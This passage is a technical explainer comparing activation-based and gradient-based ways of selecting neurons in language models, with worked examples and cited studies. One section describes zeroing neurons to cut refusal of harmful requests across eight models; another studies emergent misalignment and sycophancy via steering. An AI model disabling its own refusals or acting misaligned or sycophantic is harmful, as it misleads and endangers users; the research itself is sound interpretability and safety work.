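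Many neurons had large gradients but nearly the same activation on both prompts. Many others had very different activations but almost no gradient. According to the researcher, neither kind transferred the fact. Neuron L19.270, in layer 19, had both a large gradient and a large activation difference at the last token. Patching it raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability to 15.4%, while the logit of "Austin" hardly changed. The researcher credits the whole increase to this neuron in the summary, but describes a patch at several token positions in the detailed account, so the neuron's own share is uncertain. It made up roughly 70 to 80% of that patch's predicted effect. The predicted change in the logit difference was 7.7, about a third more than the measured change.

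The project also included neuron L18.3428, which had one of the largest negative activations but was not among the top neurons for "Austin". Setting its activation to zero reduced the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" by only about 0.14 logits.

The researcher also patched the top-scoring neurons of several layers together on the same pair of prompts. "Sacramento" overtook "Austin" in 9 of 12 runs, and five neurons from layers 18 to 25 could be enough. Patching random neurons had almost no effect, and reversing the sign of the patch reversed the effect every time.

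These results deserve limited weight. The project took about 20 hours and has not been peer reviewed. The factual experiments rest mainly on one pair of prompts in one model, and the researcher chose layer 19 by feel after several other approaches had failed. One reader objected that sorting neurons by gradient would find a small set with a large effect even in a random network. The comparison with random neurons does not answer this objection, because those were not the top-ranked neurons from any sorting. The formula also implies that neurons high on only one factor will score low, so the patching results are the only real evidence.

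### Where to cut the finished ranking

Suppose the highest scores in layer 1 of a two-layer model are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and those in layer 2 are 5, 4 and 3. Selecting the top two per layer keeps the neurons with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 5 and 4 and drops the one with a score of 3. Selecting the top four overall keeps 5, 4, 3 and 0.3. A cut-off at 20% of the maximum, here 1.0, keeps only 5, 4 and 3.

Taking a fixed number of neurons per layer suits researchers who want to follow a computation through the whole network. But it selects as many neurons from layers that are irrelevant to the output as from the layers that matter most, where it leaves out strong neurons. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) selects the top five neurons in each layer by activation. It also compares this rule with a top-k over the whole model and with cut-offs based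 on the score, and keeps the rule that worked best in one of its own experiments. Choosing a rule this way is practical, but it tends to make the reported result look better than it would be on new data.

A top-k over the whole model ranks neurons from all layers together. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) does this in two steps for each token, first taking the top 64 neurons in every layer and then the top 500 of these. The first step is meant to save computation. It also limits each layer to 64 neurons, so the 500 must come from at least eight layers.

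The budget can also be a percentage. *From Heads to Neurons* compares several ways of choosing neurons and uses each to select the top 1% of all MLP neurons, which would be about 4,600 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B. Such comparisons need equal budgets because ablating more neurons usually does more damage, regardless of the selection method.

If the cut-off is a fraction of the highest score, the number of neurons kept varies with the prompt. It is small when a few neurons dominate and large when many have similar scores. The weakness is that the cut-off depends entirely on the highest score, so one outlier can exclude neurons whose own effects haven't changed. In the A, B, C example, 20% of the maximum is 0.6, which keeps B and A. If the prompt also activates a neuron with a score of 20, perhaps one that promotes any capitalised word, the cut-off rises to 4 and excludes both.

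These rules always select at least one neuron, because there is always a top five and a maximum, even if no neuron has a noticeable effect on the output. Only a measurement on the model can show whether any neuron does. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers typically follow a gradient ranking with a causal test.

### Knowledge neurons: agreement across paraphrases

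A cut-off on one prompt also lets through neurons that respond to its wording or grammar. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to filter these out by requiring neurons to score highly on several paraphrases of the same fact. They worked with BERT-base, an older model with 36,864 MLP neurons that fills in blanks in a text. Their method has four steps:

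1. Write several prompts that express the same fact with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".
2. Score each neuron at the blank on every prompt. The metric is the probability of the correct answer, and the score is the activation times an average of the gradient at 20 points between zero and the actual activation (a later section explains why one would average).
3. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score.
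4. Keep only the neurons that pass on more than 70% of the prompts. For each type of fact, raise or lower this percentage in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

The fourth step assumes that the paraphrases share the fact but little else. With nine prompts and a requirement of 70%, a neuron has to pass for at least seven of them. The survey mentions a similar rule, an intersection of high scores, in a method for finding neurons involved when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned.

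The method found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, but Dai and colleagues had adjusted the percentage until the result fell in that range. The average is therefore not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

For comparison, the same steps with the plain activation as the score gave 3.96 neurons per fact. Setting the neurons from the gradient-based selection to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. With the activation-based selection, setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability by 1.5% and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%.

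The overlap between facts helps to explain the gap. Two facts of different types, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 0.09 neurons under gradient-based selection and 1.92 under activation-based selection. Many of the neurons selected by activation were active all the time. Their average activation was 2.47 on texts that mention both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 2.24 on random texts. For the gradient-based neurons, the averages were 0.49 and −0.02.

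Requiring agreement across paraphrases removes neurons that are too specific to one wording, but not overly general ones, such as neurons that are always active and so pass on every paraphrase. In this experiment, the gradient was the main filter for overly general neurons.

To change a single fact, Dai and colleagues also dropped every neuron that had been selected for 10% or more of the facts of the same type, to avoid disturbing those facts. After they edited the output weights of the remaining neurons, the new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To erase a whole type of fact, such as people's birthplaces, they instead kept the 20 neurons selected most often for facts of that type. A later section covers the dispute over whether any of these neurons store facts.

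### Query-relevant neurons: removing what many questions share

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, removed widely shared neurons as a standard part of the selection. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, which has 352,256 MLP neurons. To handle answers longer than one word, they made each question multiple-choice and had the model reply with only the letter of the correct option. The metric is the probability of that letter.

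For each question, they used three prompt templates, shuffled the answer options, and added up a neuron's scores over the templates. The score again averages the gradient between zero and the neuron's actual activation, this time at 16 points. A neuron's score has to reach 0.2 times the highest score, as in the knowledge-neuron method.

Because Llama's MLPs are gated, Chen and colleagues had to decide which part of a neuron to score. They chose the linear factor f = w_in · x instead of the full activation h = g × f, where g is the gate value after Swish. For the simple product, this makes no difference as long as the gate stays fixed, because

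f × ∂m/∂f = f × g × ∂m/∂h = h × ∂m/∂h

The same holds at every point of their average, so scoring f and scoring g should give identical scores. They report that scoring f selected better neurons, but the difference probably comes from some detail of how they computed the scores.

The new steps deal with neurons that pass the cut-off on many questions. If n of N questions select a neuron, its score is multiplied by

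log(N / (n + 1))

Search engines use the same idea to give less weight to words that occur in most documents. In the dataset with 552 questions, the factor is about 5.6 for a neuron selected for only one question, about 1.2 for one selected for 30% of the questions, and practically zero for one selected for all of them. Chen and colleagues take the 20 neurons with the highest adjusted scores for each question and remove any that were selected for more than 30% of all questions. This leaves an average of about 13 neurons per question in the dataset of school subjects and about 15 in the dataset of languages. The researchers chose these settings using 50 separate biology questions.

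By projecting neurons' output weights onto the vocabulary, Chen and colleagues found that one deleted neuron in the last layer promotes the letter "B" and another promotes "C". Others promote punctuation, the names of months, or common words such as "in" and "and". When the correct option is B, the "B" neuron does raise the probability of the answer, so an accurate score should be high, even though the neuron has nothing to do with biology or physics. An average baseline would not reliably remove it, since a neuron that is active only when a "B" is due may have an average close to zero.

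The selection was tested by setting the neurons selected for a question to zero, then comparing the change in the probability of the correct answer for that question with the change for unrelated questions. The ratio of the first change to the second should be high if the neurons are specific to the question.

| Selection | Ratio, school subjects | Ratio, languages |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.55 | 1.0 |
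| Gradient-based score only | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Score with the weighting for shared neurons | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Score with the weighting and the deletion | 5.6 | 36.0 |

Without the filters, the selected neurons affected unrelated questions about school subjects nearly as much as the questions they came from. Deleting neurons shared by many questions made the largest difference in both datasets. The ratios exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because this deletion lowers the effect on unrelated questions almost by construction, and a ratio can become very large when its denominator is close to zero. But the results also improved on a measure that doesn't use these ratios. Setting the selected neurons to zero flipped the model's answer on 18.2% of the subject questions and 24.8% of the language questions, compared with 3.8% and 16.0% for an adapted version of the knowledge-neuron method.

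Such a filter's results depend on the pool of questions. In the dataset of school subjects, each of the six subjects makes up less than 20% of the questions, so a neuron that helps with every chemistry question and no others stays below the 30% limit. In a pool that is half chemistry and half physics, the filter would remove the same neuron. Whatever the pool, it removes neurons that a model needs for every question, such as those it uses to work out that it should reply with a letter. The remaining neurons distinguish one question from the others in the pool, but the list leaves out some that the answer depends on just as much.

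## How gradient scores compare with activation-only selection

Gradient-based selection clearly outperformed activation-based selection in the BERT experiments on knowledge neurons, but those experiments used a small model and short factual answers. Later comparisons use models of up to 12 billion parameters and several kinds of test. In most of them, scores that include a gradient did better, but in one, activations alone outperformed the plain product of activation and gradient.

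### Groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

The cleanest comparison comes from Shilov and colleagues, who changed the score and left the rest of their pipeline as it was. They look for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that work together on many different prompts. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Score every neuron at the last position of each prompt and keep the top five in each of the first 30 layers. The last two layers are left out because the scores there are less concentrated in a few neurons.
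2. Link two neurons if they are selected together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Split the resulting network into groups with a standard community-detection algorithm, at several levels of coarseness. A group can have up to 128 neurons.
4. Test each group by setting neurons to zero at the last position of a prompt.

A group has to pass three tests on a prompt, all within the same set of layers. Setting the group to zero must clearly change the model's prediction. Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero must leave the prediction nearly intact. Setting the group and the other neurons to zero together must clearly change the prediction, since otherwise the second test would be easy to pass in layers that don't matter. In the second and third tests, Shilov and colleagues leave unchanged a few neurons that are important on a large share of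 prompts.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures changes in the prediction. It is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. A prediction counts as clearly changed if the divergence is at least 0.7, and as nearly intact if it is at most 0.2. A prompt counts as explained if some group passes in at least one layer, so the explanation may cover only a small part of what the model does.

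To compare scores, they searched for groups on one million prompts and tested those groups on about 850,000. The results below cover the first 10,000 groups and use the absolute values of all scores.

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| z-score of activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
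| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| z-score of activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The metric in this table is the log-probability of the model's top prediction. The product explained 8.88% of prompts when the metric instead used the actual next token in the text, and 8.74% when it used the margin between the top two predictions. Every score that used a gradient did at least twice as well as any score that didn't.

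The activation-only scores did slightly worse than the shuffled groups, but this does not mean that they are worse than choosing neurons at random, because the shuffled groups still consist of neurons that a gradient-based score had selected. Shilov and colleagues made them by taking groups found with the product that had explained at least one prompt, then exchanging neurons between those groups within each layer. Groups drawn at random from the whole layer would probably explain far fewer prompts.

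We can work out exactly what the gradient adds in this experiment. Because a neuron acts on the rest of the network only through h × w_out, its gradient is the dot product of w_out with G, the gradient of m with respect to the residual stream just after that layer, and

|h × ∂m/∂h| = |h| × ‖w_out‖ × ‖G‖ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between w_out and G. On a given prompt, ‖G‖ is the same for all neurons in a layer, so it has no influence on which five come out on top. The product thus differs from activation times output length only in the factor |cos θ|, which measures whether the neuron pushes the residual stream in a direction that matters for m. Leaving out this one factor reduces the share of explained prompts from 9.94% to 2.74%. The length of the output vector makes almost no difference.

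### Whether zero ablation favours the product

Shilov and colleagues test their groups with zero ablation, which probably favors scores with a zero baseline, such as the product. Using the z-score, whose baseline is a neuron's average activation, lowered the results both with the gradient (from 9.94% to 9.04%) and without it (from 2.72% to 2.53%). With mean ablation as the test, the z-score might have given the higher results.

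However, the choice of test is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between scores with and without a gradient. Activation magnitude also has a zero baseline, since |h| is how far zero ablation moves a neuron's activation. The gradient alone has no baseline, yet it explained more than twice as many prompts as activation magnitude.

A more important limitation is that all three tests measure changes in the model's output, so a score that takes the output into account should do well on them. The tests don't show whether the selected neurons are easier to describe or better at detecting a concept.

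The percentages also depend on the rest of the pipeline, which spared the same set of generally important neurons in every run. An activation-only score would probably have flagged a different set. In the single model tested, even the best score left about 90% of prompts unexplained.

### Recovering known arithmetic neurons

Before searching for new groups, Shilov and colleagues checked whether the product finds neurons that others had identified with other methods. Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that take part in addition. The model uses these neurons both for sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. Feucht and colleagues first learned which directions inside the model carry the result of the addition, then picked the neurons whose output weights align with those directions.

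Shilov and colleagues averaged the absolute value of the product over 256 prompts for each type of question and looked at the top 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. For hours, months and weekdays, the reference set has fewer than 28 members.

| Type of question | Known neurons in the top 40 |
|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| Hours | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| Months | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 (93%) |

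Forty neurons picked at random would contain 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons on average, so the overlap is far beyond chance. But the check started from the right layer and did not include a ranking by activation alone, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to the gradient. Some overlap is also to be expected, because Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by the direction of their output weights, and the gradient depends on that direction too, through cos θ.

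At least half of the neurons in each top 40 were not in the reference set. Some of them may belong to the addition mechanism, in which case Feucht and colleagues missed them. Others may help with the answer in a more general way, such as by making any number more likely.

### Removing the lowest-ranked rows

If a ranking is good, deleting the lowest-ranked units should do little damage. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting parts of five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It compared seven ways of ranking: random, three based on weights or activations, two based on gradients, and a consensus of the two gradient-based rankings. The gradient-based methods are integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a range of values, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which modifies the backward pass.

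They computed the data-dependent rankings on 128 short samples of Wikipedia text and measured the damage by perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the unmodified model has a perplexity of 10.6. These are the values after removing 30% of the units:

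| Ranking | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Average size of weights | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Weights × typical input (Wanda) | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Relevance propagation | 830.4 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus of the two gradient methods | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

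Removing the units with the lowest mean activation from Llama 3.1 raises its perplexity above about 128,000, the level it would have if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Only the gradient-based rankings leave a model that still resembles a language model, and it is severely damaged. The unmodified model's average accuracy on eight standard tests is 67%. It falls to 38% with integrated gradients and to 29% with relevance propagation, which is no better than the 30% with mean activation.

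Eswar and colleagues summarise each ranking by the difference between the table's two columns. This difference is not very informative at 30%, because removing the highest-ranked units wrecks the model under every ranking, including the random one, and it then matters little whether the perplexity is 900,000 or 8 million.

The results for removing only 5% of units are more useful. Removing a random 5% gave a perplexity of 101 in one set of runs and 5,647 in another. Removing the top 5% gave 715,000 for mean activation, 653,000 for integrated gradients and 611,000 for relevance propagation, so mean activation also ranked units that the model depends on heavily at the top. Its ranking failed at the bottom, where removing the lowest 5% gave a perplexity of 4,175, compared with 13.3 for integrated gradients. This failure matters more for pruning than for interpretability research, which relies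 on the top of the ranking. But 5% is still about 69,000 units, and finding units that the whole model depends on is easier than finding those behind one behaviour.

### Why the audit may be unfair to activations

The "neurons" in this audit are rows of weight matrices. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,376,256 of them across its attention layers and MLPs. Two thirds of these rows hold the vectors w_gate and w_in. Deleting either vector silences the corresponding MLP neuron, because it sets one of the two factors in the neuron's activation to zero. Deleting a row of the down-projection instead removes one coordinate of everything the layer adds to the residual stream.

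Eswar and colleagues calculate "mean activation" by averaging the absolute output of each row. For a gate row, that is the absolute value of w_gate · x before the Swish function. If w_gate · x is −8 on most tokens, Swish turns it into almost zero and the neuron is practically off, but its gate row would still rank as highly active. A score based on the neuron's actual activation h would rank it low.

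The audit also ranks all the model's rows together. If the rows of one matrix typically produce smaller values than those of another, a ranking by mean activation will remove the first matrix's rows before the second's, regardless of their importance. Gradient-based scores are less exposed to this problem because they depend less on scale. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient-based rankings were negatively correlated with the rankings based on weights and activations (between −0.30 and −0.58). Differences in scale plausibly account for part of this, although Eswar and colleagues did not test it.

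Mean activation did do well in one case. On Gemma-3-12B, removing the 5% or 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left the perplexity at 19.0, the same as for the unmodified model. Selecting the rows by integrated gradients instead raised it to 45.1 at 5% and 57.1 at 10%. The rows with the lowest mean activation probably did almost nothing on this kind of text, and finding such rows doesn't require a gradient. The advantage disappeared at 20%, where selecting by mean activation gave an extremely high perplexity, compared with 70.8 for integrated gradients.

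The audit did not include the simple product of activation and gradient. Its results support this product only indirectly, through integrated gradients, the most similar method in the table.

### Repeatable rankings can still be wrong

Researchers sometimes check a ranking by computing it again on different data. Eswar and colleagues computed each ranking for Llama 3.1 8B from 8 text samples and compared it with the ranking from all 128. The rank correlation was 0.9998 for Wanda, 0.994 for mean activation, 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for relevance propagation. Wanda and mean activation were much worse at finding dispensable rows than the other two methods, even though their rankings were more repeatable.

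This makes sense, because weights do not change and average activations settle after a few samples, whether or not they are related to importance. Getting the same list of neurons twice is therefore not evidence that the list is right. But of the two gradient methods, the more repeatable one was also better at finding dispensable rows, so repeatability may be useful for choosing among similar scores or deciding how many prompts to average over.

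### A case where activation magnitude did better

In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues wanted to make models more efficient by switching off neurons not needed for the current token. For each token, they kept a fixed share of the MLP neurons and attention heads in every layer, choosing those with the highest scores, and set the rest to zero. They compared the model's answers to TruthfulQA benchmark questions with reference answers using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences (higher is better). The full Llama 3 8B model scores 26.5.

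| Score used to keep neurons | 20% kept | 50% kept | 80% kept | 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation magnitude | 2.8 | 13.6 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Gradient alone | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Product, signed | 1.7 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 20.7 |
| Product, absolute | 3.2 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Product with a correction | 8.0 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 29.3 |

Activation magnitude beat the signed product at every level from 20% to 80%. It also did better over most of that range on the study's three smaller models.

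The sign is part of the explanation. Ranking by the signed product removes the neurons with the most negative scores first, even though they have large effects. This can destabilise the network, as Molchanov and colleagues had found in an image classifier. Using absolute values more than doubled the BLEU score at 50%, but the score was still below that of activation magnitude.

In addition, the score estimates the effect of removing one neuron while all the others stay in place. Song and colleagues point out that switching off some neurons changes the scores of the rest, in the same layer and in later ones. When half of a layer is off, the gradients from the intact model may no longer apply. Removing the neurons with the smallest activations is probably safer then, because it keeps the layer's output close to what it was, regardless of how later layers use it.

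To deal with this, Song and colleagues add a correction to each neuron's product:

½ × |h| × √(sum of the squared gradients of all neurons in the layer)

The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction alone ranks neurons by activation magnitude. The corrected score is therefore a weighted sum of the product and the magnitude. If all 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B had gradients of equal size, the correction would be about 60 times as large as the product, and the ranking would hardly differ from a ranking by magnitude. Real gradients are unequal, so the product has more influence. Still, the formula does not readily explain why the corrected score does so much better than magnitude alone.

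The measurements are also noisy. When neurons were selected by activation magnitude, the model scored 18.7 with 70% of them active but only 15.0 with 90%, and selection by the corrected score sometimes beat the full model. The exact differences are therefore not very reliable. The general result is still believable, and it means the product can be a good guide to which few neurons matter most on a prompt but a poor guide to which half of the network can be removed.

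Song and colleagues set up the comparison differently from the audit, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. They ranked neurons within each layer, separately for every token, by activation after the nonlinearity. This removes two of the disadvantages that activations had in the audit.

*Identification of Knowledge Neurons in Protein Language Models* (Nori, Singireddy and Ten Have, 2023) found almost no difference between the two approaches when few neurons remained. The study trained a model with 8 million parameters to sort enzymes into six classes, then removed neurons from its attention layers. Keeping the top half gave an accuracy of 35.5% with integrated gradients and 28.5% with activations. Keeping the top 10% gave 28.9% with both, and keeping 1% gave 29.7% with both. The full model reached 91.3%, so all of these smaller models had lost most of their accuracy. Those with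 the same accuracy may be predicting one class for almost every enzyme, in which case their scores would be little help in judging either selection method.

### Steering with SAE latents

The comparisons so far all tested selections by removing components. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested theirs by steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction in the model's activations as it generates text. Their first model had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had started to behave badly on unrelated topics too, which is known as emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of completions from it, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. They subtracted each latent's attribution for the good answer from its attribution for the bad one and kept the 100 latents with the largest differences.

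For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved model. They then steered with each latent from both lists, trying to make the misaligned model behave better and the well-behaved model behave worse, and had GPT-5 grade the results. A second case study used the same method with 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes agreed with users when it should not have.

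In both case studies and in both directions, more latents from the attribution list than from the activation-only list changed the model's behaviour, and the average change was larger. The same latent topped the attribution list in both studies. Steering with it also worsened the well-behaved model more than steering with any other latent on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent because steering with it leads to aggressive and inflammatory text.

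However, the two lists differ in more than the use of gradients. The attribution list comes from comparing good and bad answers from one model, while the activation list comes from comparing two models. Fine-tuning can change many activations that have nothing to do with the bad behaviour, and those changes would enter only the activation list. Some of the attribution list's advantage may therefore come from a better comparison rather than from the gradient.

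The activation method could not simply use the same pairs, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing compute attribution on the prompt tokens, which are the same for both answers. The activations there are therefore identical, and only the gradients differ. A fairer comparison would measure activations on the answer tokens. Still, attribution has the practical advantage that it can find differences in a single model at positions where the activations don't differ.

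Steering also tests whether a latent can control the model's behaviour, rather than whether the behaviour depends on that latent. Steering the misaligned model towards better behaviour comes closer to testing dependence, but subtracting a latent's direction can push the latent's value well below normal.

Nobody in these studies repeated the steering comparison with neurons, so whether the result carries over to them is an open question. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, meaning that a similarly small number of either can account for a behaviour. This makes it plausible that the same selection methods work for both.

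### Where activations are enough

Activation-only selection can find neurons that control a behaviour if the prompts are chosen well. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) used only forward passes to study how language models refuse harmful requests. They recorded activations at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, and selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose average activation differed most between the two sets. They excluded neurons that were among the most active on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts.

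Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the refusal rate in all eight instruction-tuned models tested, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters, and by more than half in six of them. The models still wrote fluent text, and their average accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within one percentage point of the original. The selected neurons clearly had a role in refusal, although they were found without gradients.

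The method probably benefited from averaging over two sets of prompts, which cancels much of the activity caused by the wording of individual prompts, and from excluding generally active neurons, the kind that spoiled activation-based selection in BERT. The selected neurons were also concentrated in roughly the last tenth of the layers, so a large difference in activation is less likely to be lost before it reaches the output. However, ranking raw differences across all layers favours layers with large activations, which may partly explain why late layers dominate.

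Herring and colleagues did not compare their selection with a gradient-based one, so their results show that activations were sufficient here, but not that they were better. They also ran into the main weakness of activation differences, which is that they can look much the same whether or not the neurons control the behavior. In the base versions of the same models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the method found neurons with similar activation differences in the same late layers, but changing those neurons altered the content of the text without turning refusal on or off.

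Activations are the natural basis for describing neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to describe neurons and published its descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as those of a human expert. Such catalogues remain in use, and in 2026 Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring the internals of language models, announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models. A general catalogue has to be useful for prompts and outputs that nobody has chosen yet, so there is no metric whose gradient could be computed. A description based on gradients would apply only to the metric used to produce it.

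Activations are also easier to use for monitoring a model while it writes, because the model already computes them to produce each token, whereas a gradient requires a backward pass every time. Song and colleagues consider that too much computation in practice. They instead compute their gradient-based scores in advance on a small set of examples, then train a small network to predict from the model's current state which neurons to keep.

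Besides taking less compute, activations are preferable for monitoring because they can reveal a concept the model is representing even if the next token does not depend on it. For example, a model may represent a question as a trick question several sentences before this affects its answer. A gradient computed from the next token could be close to zero until then. This fits Drechsel and Herbold's results on detecting concepts.

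### Choosing a score

The choice depends mainly on what the selected neurons are for. Cost matters less when there are only a few prompts.

| | Activation only | Gradient only | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per prompt | One forward pass | One forward and one backward pass | The same, plus a forward pass if there is a contrasting prompt |
| Output metric | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
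| Best suited to | Describing neurons, monitoring, detecting concepts | Finding candidates for steering | Finding neurons that an output depends on |
| Affected by a neuron's scale | Yes, unless normalised | Yes | No |
| Ranks too high | Neurons that are active on almost any text | Neurons that are inactive and would need an unrealistic change to matter | With a zero baseline, neurons that make the same contribution on almost any text |
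| Ranks too low | Neurons with weak activations but strong effects | Neurons with modest gradients but large activations | Neurons whose gradient is small at their current activation but larger on the way to the baseline |
| Removing many neurons at once | Safer within a layer, but unreliable across layers | Poor | Unreliable without a correction |

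## Saturated neurons and averaged gradients

The product of activation and gradient is accurate only if m changes at a constant rate between the neuron's actual activation and its baseline value. This assumption fails badly under saturation, when m has levelled off and the gradient is close to zero, although m would fall a long way if the activation moved far enough. A saturated neuron can therefore rank near the bottom of the list even though the output depends on it, so researchers would never patch it.

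### A neuron on a plateau

Suppose m = 4 tanh(h), where h is the neuron's activation and tanh rises steeply around zero, then flattens out towards 1. At h = 3, m is 3.98 and the gradient is 4 × (1 − tanh²(3)), or about 0.039. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives 0.12. Setting the neuron to zero would lower m by 3.98, more than 30 times as much.

The reverse error also occurs. If m is zero up to h = 1 and then rises with a slope of 1, a neuron at h = 1.1 has a product of 1.1, but zeroing it lowers m by only 0.1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give an example of this kind to show that the product can overshoot. (They put the activation just below the threshold, where the gradient is actually zero, but the point holds just above it.)

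An MLP neuron in a Llama-type model has no upper limit on its activation, so the plateau usually comes from later steps in the computation. Later layers rescale the residual vector to a standard length before using it, so when a neuron's output already dominates the vector, increasing its activation has little further effect. Attention can saturate too, as the next section explains. The metric may also cause the plateau, since a probability of 99.9% can hardly rise further. Using logits instead of probabilities removes only this last cause.

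Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that their attribution score is decent only if the gradient is mostly constant between the actual activation and the baseline. They use it anyway and mention averaging the gradient as a possible refinement.

### Integrated gradients

The standard repair is to measure the gradient at several points between the baseline and the actual activation and take the average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method, called integrated gradients, to score the inputs of a network. For a single neuron with activation h and baseline b, the score is

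IG = (h − b) × ∫₀¹ m′(b + α(h − b)) dα

where m′ is the gradient of m with respect to the neuron's activation, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activation. If nothing else moves, the integral of the slope is just the total change in m, so the score equals m(h) − m(b) exactly. In the tanh example, this is 3.98.

In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over n steps:

IG ≈ (h − b) × (1/n) × Σ m′(b + (k/n)(h − b)), for k = 1 to n

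With ten steps, the activations in the example are 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3.0. The gradients at these points are 3.66, 2.85, 1.95, 1.22, 0.72, 0.41, 0.23, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.04. Their average is 1.13, and multiplying by 3 gives 3.39. That is far better than 0.12 but still 15% too low, because the formula uses the gradient at the right-hand end of each step, where the curve is flatter than in the rest of the step.

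| Where one takes the gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Only at the actual activation, h = 3 | 0.12 |
| Only at the baseline, h = 0 | 12 |
| Right-hand ends of ten steps | 3.39 |
| Left-hand ends of ten steps | 4.57 |
| Midpoints of ten steps | 3.98 |
| Exact effect of zeroing | 3.98 |

The right-hand sum needs 30 steps to get within 5% of the exact value here, but three midpoints give 3.97. Midpoints take no more computation per step than the right-hand sum, so it makes sense to try them before adding steps. They will not always do this well, since a network's response can be much less smooth than tanh.

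Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually kept the error within 5%. For a translation model, they needed 100 to 1,000. Studies of language models often use far fewer. For example, Arora and colleagues used ten steps for neurons.

### What the scores add up to

Using integrated gradients on a single neuron wastes computation, because one ablation run gives the exact answer. The method saves computation only when many neurons move from their baselines to their actual activations together, since each backward pass then gives the gradients for all of them. But when the neurons move together, a neuron's score no longer measures the effect of ablating it alone.

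If all neurons in a layer move together from their baseline to their actual activations, their scores add up to the resulting change in m, a property called completeness. Each score is therefore one neuron's share of a joint effect, and that share can differ from the effect of ablating the neuron alone.

Suppose m = 4 tanh(h₁ + h₂), with activations of 2 and 1 and baselines of zero. The three measures are:

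| | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 0.93 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.65 | 1.33 | 3.98 |

Zeroing both neurons lowers m by 3.98, so only the scores in the last row account for the joint effect. They assign a third of it to the second neuron, although zeroing that neuron alone would hardly change m. For that neuron, 1.33 is the better score if one plans to ablate a group, and 0.12 if one plans to ablate a single neuron.

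The first neuron ranks above the second in all three rows. Saturation distorts a ranking mainly when it affects some neurons more than others. If a third neuron contributed 0.5 to m by a separate, unsaturated route, it would rank above both neurons in the table by the product, although zeroing the first neuron has a larger effect than zeroing the third.

Completeness does not guarantee that every important neuron gets a high score. Suppose m is the smaller of two neurons' activations, which are 1 and 3, with baselines of zero. Setting either neuron to zero lowers m by 1. But as both activations rise in proportion from zero, the first is always smaller, so the gradient of m with respect to the second is always zero. Integrated gradients therefore give the first neuron a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, as does the plain product. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to compare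 their method with one that averages over different orders of switching inputs on, which gives each input half the credit. They call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". However, researchers who want to find every neuron whose removal matters would miss the second neuron if they relied on integrated gradients.

### Blending the input and neuron conductance

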